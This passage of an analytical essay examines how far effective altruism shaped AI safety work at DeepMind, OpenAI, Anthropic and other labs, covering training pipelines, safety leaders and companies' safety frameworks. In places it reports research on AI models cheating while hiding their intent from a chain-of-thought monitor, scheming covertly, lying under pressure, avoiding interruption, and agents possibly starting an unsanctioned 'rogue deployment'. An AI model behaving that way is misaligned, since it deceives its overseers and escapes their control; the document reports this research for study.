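So EA cannot have been the source of DeepMind's early interest in safety. If anything, Karnofsky and Amodei later came to share a concern that Legg and Tallinn already had.

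### The terms of the sale to Google

DeepMind had enough money at first but later ran uncomfortably short, which led to its sale to Google in 2014. According to the second review's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time raising money. The founders got some safety terms in the deal. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) mentions a ban on using the technology for weapons and an oversight committee, which the press at the time called an ethics board.

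These terms are good evidence of what the founders believed. In 2014 no regulator was asking for an ethics board, and no EA funder had yet given a frontier developer a large grant with safety conditions. The founders presumably could have asked for something else.

The terms of the sale are much weaker evidence that safety commitments survive a change of owner. Google never announced who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get more independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021. In 2025 Google also revised its published AI principles to drop a promise not to build AI for weapons, though that promise was separate from the terms of the sale. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but DeepMind's founders had sold their company and could probably have done little if Google ignored the ethics board.

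### Safety research inside the company

According to TIME, Legg has led DeepMind's technical AGI safety team since the company's early days. He clearly remained interested in safety once he had the backing of a large company.

DeepMind did some of its early safety research with people close to EA. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, published a paper on interrupting an AI system safely. If people keep stopping a robot before it earns its reward, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods do not have this problem and others can be changed to remove it.

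Legg and five co-authors also wrote the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Scott Alexander lists among EA's achievements. DeepMind's interest in safety was older than EA, so Alexander's best example came partly from a company that EA did not start and barely funded.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and calls its danger thresholds "critical capability levels". The company revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The framework is weaker evidence of Legg's convictions than the terms of the sale are, because Anthropic and OpenAI had each published something similar in 2023 and governments had begun to ask for such documents. Google DeepMind may well have been following companies with closer EA ties when it published the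 framework.

Google has paid for all of DeepMind's safety work since 2014, so the researchers have not needed donors. They depend on Google instead, which has much more money than Coefficient Giving.

### DeepMind without the Summit

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher, so the founding team did not depend on the rationalists. But few investors in 2010 would have backed a London company that planned to build AGI, and Yudkowsky's introduction led to one who would, Peter Thiel. Without that introduction, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, because by 2012 Thiel thought the idea had become mainstream, and Elon Musk was among those who invested before the sale. It might also never have started, because without money Legg and Hassabis could easily have given up and taken other jobs.

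If DeepMind had never existed, Google would still have become a leading AI developer, because it had its own research group, Google Brain, from 2011. But it might not have had an AGI safety team so early. Meta was also rich and hired excellent researchers, but Yann LeCun, who ran its AI laboratory, thought fears of AI catastrophe were misplaced. Meta's safety grade is far below Google DeepMind's. This suggests that the convictions of a few senior people matter a great deal, whether or not those people are effective altruists.

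The introduction to Thiel may also have sped up AI. The first review of Mallaby's book describes DeepMind's founders as the team that would "inaugurate the AI race". Yudkowsky, who wanted the safety problem solved before anyone built a powerful system, helped them get their first investment. This was less unusual for the Singularity Institute than it now seems, because in 2008 it had helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's own project to build AGI. Legg also warned of a danger of this kind in 2011, saying that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry about AI, companies and governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race.

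DeepMind fits the founding view poorly. Its safety grade is not far below OpenAI's, although none of its founders was an effective altruist when they started it and EA-linked investors held only about 1 per cent of it. Legg had been reading and arguing with Yudkowsky for years, and a rationalist found DeepMind its first investor. A defender of the founding view could cite these contacts, but they are links to the rationalist movement, which existed before EA. DeepMind's early concern with safety may not have depended on either movement.

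## How safety researchers reach the laboratories

Shane Legg came to AI safety more or less on his own. Students today can follow an established route into the field, and EA and rationalist organisations built nearly all of it. Anthropic draws on these communities more than its competitors do. It is much less clear how many researchers would have reached a safety team without this route, and OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after the leaders of its best-known safety team had left.

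### From a student group to a safety team

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, went through several of the steps himself. He organised the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, around the time of his physics doctorate. He then joined the MATS pilot, which had about five participants and no open applications. All of them were nominated from the first round of an online AI safety course that BlueDot Impact now runs, as he explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Oliver Zhang, one of the two founders of MATS, soon left to help start the Center for AI Safety.

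A typical newcomer now joins a university group on EA or AI safety, takes a BlueDot course to learn the basic arguments, and gets career advice from 80,000 Hours, whose job board lists vacancies at the laboratories. The organisations refer people to one another. MATS tells would-be applicants to read 80,000 Hours' career guide, look at a job board for effective altruists, and get experience at other programmes, such as ARENA, a technical boot camp. Coefficient Giving funds most of these steps. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, lists MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and university groups among the funder's grantees.

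MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher, often someone at a laboratory, for a few months of full-time work. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier.

The programme also brings people into a community. In a MATS survey of its early alumni, 82 per cent considered their fellow participants a large part of the programme's value, compared with 72 per cent for the mentors. Their most common publication was a post on LessWrong. One wrote that the programme had mattered more in their life than anything except reading "the sequences", Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. Another was about to interrupt a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which trains models to misbehave in order to study them. Others have joined evaluators,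 government or universities, or started their own organisations.

Applicants do not have to be effective altruists to be selected. MATS uses coding tests, and Neel Nanda, a mentor who works at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project and present the results. *Update on cause area focus working group* describes how some EA organisations debated in 2023, after the collapse of FTX, whether to recruit people directly to causes such as AI safety and say less about EA. The more they do this, the more researchers will reach the laboratories through EA-funded programmes without thinking of themselves as effective altruists.

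### How much of the field came this way

MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026. It says that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, a figure that Coefficient Giving repeats. If that rate holds for all 446, that would be about 357 people.

The share of the field made up of MATS alumni depends on the field's size, which nobody knows very well. A count in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical. It included only about 40 technical workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. On this count, MATS alumni could be almost a third of the field. But Kidd thinks the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, which would make their share about 9 to 18 per cent.

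The lower count probably makes the field look more EA-linked than it is. Its compiler used an AI tool to search for organisations that work on AI safety, then estimated their staff from their websites. One reader, who works at a Berkeley research centre on the list, objected that this misses many people who work on safety at places that don't use the label, especially universities, as well as several Chinese groups. The missing people are probably less connected to EA than those on the list.

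The 80 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. The 2024 survey of early alumni found a similar 78 per cent working on alignment, but this included 29 per cent who were doing research independently, which can mean a productive year on a grant or a long search for a job. Only 46 per cent of the alumni replied, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since a rough check of alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, also suggested that about 80 per cent stay in the field. A later survey doesn't help much, because MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer it.

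### Would they have come anyway?

Even a perfect count of alumni would not measure a programme's effect. People apply to MATS because they already want to work on AI safety, and MATS then picks those who seem most likely to succeed at it.

Of the people who took BlueDot's alignment course in 2022, 123 were later working more or less full time on AI safety, including 18 who had been doing so before the course started. BlueDot estimates that 20 of the other 105 would not be in the field if they had not taken the course, and that it helped the remaining 85 find better jobs or do their jobs better. That share, about one in five, is twice what 80,000 Hours assumed, but it still means that most of the newcomers would have entered the field without the course. The estimate is based on what people said about their own plans and influences, and BlueDot has an interest in a high number.

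MATS has asked its participants similar questions. In the winter of 2023–24, 24 per cent said that without the programme they would have been doing alignment research independently, and 21 per cent that they would have had a technical job unrelated to alignment. Of the early alumni who had published something, 78 per cent said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is a weak claim.

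The evaluator Apollo Research is an example of the problem. One respondent to the survey of early alumni wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But on the podcast, Kidd named Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, among the programme's prodigies, and said that with such people "our main job is just to get out of their way". Both could be right if Hobbhahn would have done well anywhere but met the people he needed at MATS.

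A better test would compare applicants who only just got into MATS with those who only just missed. MATS now scores its applicants, so it may have the data, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison. Even this comparison would measure the effect of MATS, not of EA, because many rejected applicants can try another programme with the same funders.

Coefficient's surveys cover more of the route and included staff at AI laboratories. Most respondents credited a recruiting or training project. But Eli Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, explains that it concentrated on people who Open Philanthropy thought had been influenced by something fairly recently, because the aim was to learn which projects were working. That suits a grantmaker but makes the survey a poor guide to the whole field. Rose's analysis also defined "EA-adjacent" ideas broadly, occasionally including those of futurists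 such as Ray Kurzweil. By that definition, even Legg, who read Kurzweil, had an EA-adjacent start.

If Anthropic has 300 good candidates but money for only 100 alignment researchers, the route affects who gets the jobs and has little effect on how much research Anthropic does. If it can find only 60 good candidates, each additional one increases the amount of research. Kidd says the second situation is the real one, because hiring managers have the money and the need but find few people who meet their standards. He also says Anthropic's alignment science team was trying to triple in size every year. Kidd runs a training programme, so he has an interest in making this claim, but his interviews with 31 safety leads and hiring managers give him better grounds for it than most people have.

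If he is right, the laboratories would have less safety research today without these programmes, though they would still have some. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train researchers themselves, and a company short of alignment researchers could have retrained some of its machine learning engineers. This would presumably have taken longer, and the recruits would have started out knowing less about the arguments about deception that the courses teach.

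### Anthropic at the EA conference

Registrations for an EA conference provide the best evidence of how the laboratories differ. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the February 2026 conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs, although those four companies employ several times as many people.

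Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, which suggests that Anthropic sees these conferences as a good place to hire. But Anthropic had a few thousand employees by then, so only about 1 per cent had registered. The list does not show how many of the others had been to such conferences before they were hired, or how many of those who registered worked on safety. A laboratory whose staff think EA is bad for their reputation would also have few names on the list, even if many of the staff agreed with EA's ideas.

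Some ties at Anthropic are explicit. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, published a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has written that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community". He described this as a difficulty because the policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic, and the non-profits that could do the reviews may soon depend on donations from Anthropic employees.

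### The people in charge of safety

The next table lists some of the people who have led safety work at the three laboratories since 2023 and their publicly recorded ties to effective altruism. A blank entry is weak evidence that someone has no ties, since many people who sympathize with the movement never say so.

| Laboratory | Person and role | Public ties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, co-leads alignment science | Former fellow at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute; not known to identify with EA |
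| Anthropic | Evan Hubinger, leads a team that stress-tests alignment | Worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Anthropic | Holden Karnofsky, led the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy | Co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, has long led AGI safety | Early contact with rationalists; no known EA ties |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment from 2024 | Worked at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded; not known to identify with EA |
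| Google DeepMind | Rohin Shah, leads research on AGI safety | Ran EA groups at two American universities |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, co-led Superalignment until May 2024 | None known |
| OpenAI | John Schulman, led alignment from May to August 2024 | None known |
| OpenAI | Aleksander Madry, led work on dangerous capabilities until July 2024 | Open Philanthropy funded his research at MIT; not known to identify with EA |

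Only Karnofsky and Shah have clear ties to EA itself. Most of the others at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked somewhere with EA funding or rationalist roots, but in the 2010s few other places would hire anyone to work on alignment full time. Leike's fellowship at Bostrom's institute may therefore show only that he was already interested in alignment. OpenAI's leaders had the weakest ties of the three groups, so its history since 2024 helps show how much safety work depends on such ties.

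### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike were to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Part of the plan was to build an AI system good enough to do alignment research itself. Kidd says on The Cognitive Revolution that most of the AI safety community's resources now go into some version of this strategy. He credits Leike with calling such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product).

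Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder known for his work on reinforcement learning, took charge of alignment but left in August for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. Miles Brundage, who had also worked at Bostrom's institute, left in October, and OpenAI closed his team, which had worked on preparing for AGI. Lilian Weng, who led the group responsible for the safety of released models, left in November.

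OpenAI continued to publish alignment research after losing a team that had its own leaders and a promised budget, which suggests that its interest in alignment did not depend on a few people with EA ties. In March 2025 its researchers published a study in which one model read another model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they also trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. That September, OpenAI and Apollo published a method for training models not to scheme. In their tests, it reduced the rate of covert actions by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

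This research is about deception, which the timing view expects a company with few EA ties to study late. The study of cheating had senior authors with no known ties to EA, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They also had a practical reason to care, because a model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product. This counts in favour of the inevitability view.

This evidence is weaker than it might be, though. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who co-wrote the cheating study, had worked with Leike and Sutskever on Superalignment's main paper, and Gao was a regular on the Alignment Forum. OpenAI relied on Apollo, an EA-linked organization, for the tests of scheming. OpenAI's second-place safety grade in 2026 adds little, because by then the company was competing with Anthropic.

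Another reason the departures are an imperfect test is that Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, which was hiring. Without the early EA money behind Anthropic, Leike might have returned to DeepMind, where he used to work, or stayed at OpenAI and kept arguing for more computing power.

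## Safety work at Western developers with few EA ties

OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after several of its safety leaders left, but people close to EA had worked there from early on. The closest Western comparison group is Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the Canadian company Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. These companies have never had many effective altruists in charge. All six now have a written policy on severe AI risks, and some test whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. They do much less work on deception and loss of control, and several of their policies borrow from EA-linked organisations.

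### How separate the six companies are

All six have some ties to EA. xAI has the most obvious ones. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advises it, and its founder, Elon Musk, helped start OpenAI partly because he feared AI. In 2022 Musk recommended a book by William MacAskill as "a close match for my philosophy". Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's AI work in 2025, had written a paper on superintelligence with Hendrycks earlier that year.

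These ties should make the six companies look more like Anthropic than a company with no connection to EA would. If they still do less safety work than Anthropic, the comparison probably understates the difference EA makes. But xAI weakens the case for crediting EA, because it has the closest personal ties of the six and does clearly less safety work than Meta. Having a worried founder and a well-connected adviser is evidently not enough to make a company do more safety work than its less connected competitors.

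### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

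Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, but none of the six comparison companies had. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published theirs in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. Nvidia missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, still listed Nvidia as a signatory without a framework in March 2025, but Nvidia had published one by December. The timing strongly suggests that the six companies wrote frameworks because governments had asked them to.

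The European Union then produced a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI law. Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere signed all of it. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta has since done more safety testing than xAI, so the signatures were a poor guide to what the companies would do.

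### What the companies do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and checks each for nine elements:

- capability thresholds;
- security for model weights;
- safeguards on deployed models;
- conditions for halting deployment;
- conditions for halting development;
- efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests;
- a schedule for testing;
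- accountability;
- a process for updating the policy.

The table counts how many of these each company's framework had in December 2025, with weak promises counted the same as strong ones. "Weapons" means mainly biological and chemical weapons. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological threats. The scores come from the AI Safety Index of July 2026, as does most of the information on testing.

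| Company | Framework elements (of 9) | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside evaluation | Alignment research and staff | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, scheming, manipulation | UK AI Security Institute, METR | Long record, several teams | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 9 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, scheming | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, METR, British and American government institutes | Long record, several teams | 2.28 |
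| Google DeepMind | 9 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, scheming, manipulation | Apollo, METR and others | Long record, AGI safety team | 2.01 |
| Meta | 9 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, loss of control | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, METR and others | Short record, preparedness and alignment teams | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 9 | Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Not established | Mostly tools against attacks, staff not established | Not graded |
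| Amazon | 8 | Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | METR | Not established | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | Weapons, cyberattacks, honesty | Unnamed assessor, on cyberattacks | No evidence of a meaningful team | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | 5 | Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, discrimination | Not established | Mostly tools for controlling chatbots, staff not established | Not graded |
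| Cohere | 4 | Framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | Not established | Not established | Not graded |

Microsoft's and Meta's safety frameworks have as many of the listed elements as Anthropic's. Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development. xAI's lacks that, a testing schedule, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Most large companies are therefore willing to write a safety framework, but they differ more in what they do with it.

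The Future of Life Institute's index grades only two of the six, because the institute picks companies mainly by how well their models rank. Reviewers judge risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They see the same evidence for each company and decide for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute then averages their grades. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

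The institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, so its funding gives it no obvious reason to be hard on xAI. Its choice of indicators is easier to criticise. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI did not do this time, and for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. Other indicators, such as user privacy, have little to do with catastrophe.

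However, these choices do not explain the gap. On the grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety alone, Anthropic averages 2.1, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8, while Meta averages 1.0 and xAI 0.6. Meta trails OpenAI by about as much as it does on the full index.

We can't do the same for staffing. The survey asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Meta named its teams but gave no number, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave no number either.

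### Where the frameworks came from

The frameworks suggest that companies will plan for catastrophe without effective altruists on staff, though a company can also copy the plans of people close to EA. METR says that it prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the dates are consistent with its account. It introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

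The wording of Microsoft's framework offers a better test. As METR's excerpts show, Microsoft sorts a model's help with weapons into four levels:

- **Low:** the model gives no answer, or only information that is already public.
- **Medium:** it gives some help to an expert who wants to develop a known weapon.
- **High:** it gives an expert real help with a new kind of weapon, or gives a moderately skilled person real help with a known one.
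- **Critical:** it gives an expert real help with "a highly dangerous novel threat", or makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework came out in December 2023, more than a year before Microsoft's. It had the same four levels and drew the same two distinctions, between experts and less trained people and between known and new weapons. At the top level, it also referred to an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft changed some details, such as defining an expert as someone with a doctorate in a related field, but it almost certainly worked from OpenAI's document. This is unsurprising because the two companies work closely together.

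OpenAI's link to EA is looser. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Aleksander Madry, a former Open Philanthropy grantee, led the team responsible for it. But security engineers have long rated software flaws as low, medium, high or critical, so OpenAI didn't need to get that scale from METR. The part that most resembles METR's idea is the rule that the company must add safeguards before releasing a model that gets a certain test result. Microsoft's framework therefore probably derives in part from EA-linked work, through OpenAI, which mixed that work with ordinary security practice.

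Amazon seems to have borrowed too. Its "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble the "Critical Capability Levels" that Google DeepMind had published nine months earlier.

xAI mostly borrowed tests. It developed its questions about dangerous biology and chemistry with SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy has funded. To measure the risk of losing control, it uses a test of flattery that Anthropic introduced and a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will lie under pressure. Hendrycks's centre helped to create MASK. All three have EA-linked origins in the broad sense, but xAI chose its own pass marks. Its framework allows it to release a model that lies in almost half of the MASK cases. A company can evidently take over a test without the concern that led someone to write it.

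Meta's first framework was more original. Meta started from specific disasters and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" them. One was fraud on a huge scale, including scams in which a criminal spends weeks winning a victim's trust. Meta deals with such scams on its own platforms, so it had good reason to think of them without help from anyone in AI safety.

Cohere and Nvidia borrowed least from the template and say the least about catastrophe. Neither sets capability thresholds. Most of the dangers Cohere lists, which range from malware to discrimination, are product safety concerns. Its framework may be the best available indication of what companies would have written in 2025 without a template. But Cohere's models were well behind the best, so it had less reason to worry that they could help someone make a pathogen. There are too few frameworks to tell how much of the difference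 comes from the template and how much from the models' capabilities.

Someone outside METR could have had the basic idea. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and a government scientist might have thought of the same comparison. But when governments met in Seoul, they could already point to working examples. Without those, they might well have accepted a vaguer promise from the companies, at least for a year or two.

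### Meta's tests and the Frontier Risk Report

Among these developers, Meta has done the most beyond writing a safety document. Before releasing its model Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, and could not rule out that it would make an attack substantially easier. Meta therefore rated the model "high risk" without safeguards, then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. It also tested whether the model might sabotage AI research or copy itself out of Meta's control. Apollo tested whether the model was deceptive and whether it could tell when it was being tested.

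Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside testing. According to the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Meta's outside testers finished before its model went into broad use inside the company, while OpenAI's finished testing GPT-5.5 after it had. Testing an AI agent before employees start using it is much more useful if the agent might cause trouble inside the company that built it.

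Meta came to these questions late, however. It had assessed biological risk in earlier models, and its framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control only in April 2026, about two and a half years after Anthropic and OpenAI had included dangerous autonomy in their first frameworks in 2023. Part of the delay may reflect Meta's weaker models. Meta also had a change of leadership in between, and the institute's reviewers noticed that its attitude to advanced AI risks shifted afterwards. Since Wang had already worked with Hendrycks, Meta is not a clear example of a company coming to worry about loss of control on its own.

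Meta also joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in letting METR examine their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected agents to become considerably better at this within months.

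Although no law required it to, Meta took part in an inquiry into loss of control, a subject that companies without EA staff are said to neglect, and gave up the right to approve the final report. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the founding view. It is weaker evidence that the inquiry would have happened without EA, because METR designed it and carried it out. METR also did the work for free, which made it easier for Meta to agree.

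The report does not show whether Meta's agents are safer or more dangerous than Anthropic's. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend and not very relevant. Each company could also remove its own non-public information. Companies could leave quietly until they approved the use of that information, so an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI started and dropped out. According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has at least given METR access to its models for other work.

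### What companies without EA staff rarely do

Much of the safety work these companies publish helps customers use AI without embarrassment or loss. Microsoft has released PyRIT, a tool that automatically attacks models to find their weaknesses. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails keeps a chatbot to approved subjects, and Meta's Llama Guard filters harmful requests and answers. Some of these tools also make catastrophic misuse harder, but none shows whether a model would behave differently if nothing indicated that it was being monitored.

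Research on that question comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the non-profits around them. The index's reviewers gave these three companies only a D+ or a D for existential safety. They scored above the rest because they had done more relevant research and had supported outside researchers. Meta and xAI both got an F, although the reviewers welcomed Meta's recent interest in the subject. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but xAI had no procedure for using such results to decide whether to release a model. It published no tests of whether the model could speed up AI research.

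EA ties seem to make less difference when safety work becomes expensive. None of the nine companies in the index had an outsider review its own safety evaluations of the models in question, and none reported a controlled trial of whether those models helped people to cause serious harm. Several have also weakened their promises to stop:

- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but since 2026 it has promised to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead.
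- OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.
- Google DeepMind went from saying it "would" put development on hold to saying it might, and then dropped the commitment.
- Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most dangerous level with one to continue with safeguards.

Anthropic has the closest EA ties of the four, and one reviewer thought it had damaged safety frameworks across the industry by weakening its own commitments. If the reviewer is right, other companies follow Anthropic when it weakens commitments as well as when it makes them.

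On this evidence, a Western company without EA staff will write a framework when governments ask for one, and may test whether its models could help with weapons or cyberattacks and hire outsiders to check. It will rarely do its own research on deception, and Meta is the only one of the six companies known to have tested for loss of control in any depth. This is close to what the timing view predicts. But Meta, whose recent models came closest to the frontier with the fewest EA ties, also caught up most on safety work, which gives the inevitability view some support. Microsoft and Amazon would be a better test if they built models as capable as Anthropic's, especially without relying on METR or Apollo to look for deception.

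## Safety work at European, Japanese and Korean laboratories

In its figures for 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral, the best-known AI developer in Europe, a safety grade of about 0.34, the lowest of nine companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek received 0.47. Mistral is based in France, a democracy with independent courts and a free press, so the Chinese political system can't explain its low grade.

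Laboratories in Europe, Japan and South Korea make the best comparison with China because most of these countries also have small EA communities, but their laws, politics and markets are very different from China's. Germany fits less well, because its EA community is fairly large and a German donor adviser, Effektiv Spenden, helps to fund METR. If safety work is thin in all these places, the lack of EA could be the reason. But their laboratories also tend to have smaller models and less money than the leading American ones, and most are trying to catch up, any of which could be the reason instead.

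### Who promised what

Mistral, Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but only Naver published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks that March, and neither Mistral nor Samsung was among them. Both companies were still missing from METR's comparison that December.

The table gives one model for each laboratory, with its number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

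| Laboratory | Example of its models | Signed at Seoul | Framework on METR's 2025 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 (2026), 1 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Pharia-1 (2024), 7 billion | No | No |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | Has mostly combined and built on other companies' models | No | No |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | PLaMo-100B (2024), 100 billion | No | No |
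| NTT (Japan) | tsuzumi 2 (2025), 30 billion | No | No |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA X (2024), size not published | Yes | Yes |
| LG AI Research (South Korea) | K-EXAONE (2026), 236 billion | No | No |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Gauss2 (2024), size not published | Yes | No |
| Upstage (South Korea) | Solar Open (2026), about 100 billion | No | No |

Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a model with 7 or 30 billion parameters is far from the frontier. NTT designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single graphics processor, for customers who want to keep their data in-house. There would be little point in testing whether it could escape human control. A company that is absent from METR's lists may still do safety work. Apart from Mistral and Naver, none of these laboratories is known for testing dangerous capabilities, but their work gets little attention in English, and some of it may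 be hard to find from abroad.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice in July 2025, according to the *Mistral AI* entry in the Europe Alternatives software directory. Aleph Alpha signed it too. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, so signing required very little of Aleph Alpha, though it may require more of Mistral. Developers send their safety documents to the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full, so Mistral could be doing more than outsiders can see.

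Japan has applied even less pressure. Its 2025 AI law has no penalties, and its safety institute's advice on testing is voluntary.

### Naver's first framework

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine. Its first AI safety framework (Naver, 2024) divides the dangers of AI into misuse and loss of control, and defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Meta did not add loss of control to its own framework until almost two years later.

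Naver promised to check its most capable systems for this danger every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, and suggested computing power as a measure of performance. In its first framework, published in May 2024 shortly before Naver's, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 policy had used a fourfold increase and three months. Naver almost certainly took its schedule from DeepMind, which seems to have adapted Anthropic's, so the schedule probably originated with Anthropic, a company with close EA ties.

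Naver's framework left out the most important part, capability thresholds, which DeepMind's had. Naver said when it would look for "signs of alarm" but not what would count as one, so it is hard to see how a model could fail a review. METR credits Naver with a testing schedule, clear accountability and a process for updates, but not with conditions for halting development or efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests.

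For misuse, Naver had a simple decision table:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Hold back until safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Naver's example of a special purpose is making biochemical weapons. Naver did not say how much help with a weapon would put a model in that category, so the rule against release may be less strict than it sounds.

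Most of Naver's published safety work is about its products. Since 2021 the company has had a red team that attacks its models to find weaknesses, according to Asia Economy's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. Naver's researchers have also built Korean datasets to test for social bias and bad answers to sensitive questions. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) lists harmlessness, mathematics and coding among the things Naver tested.

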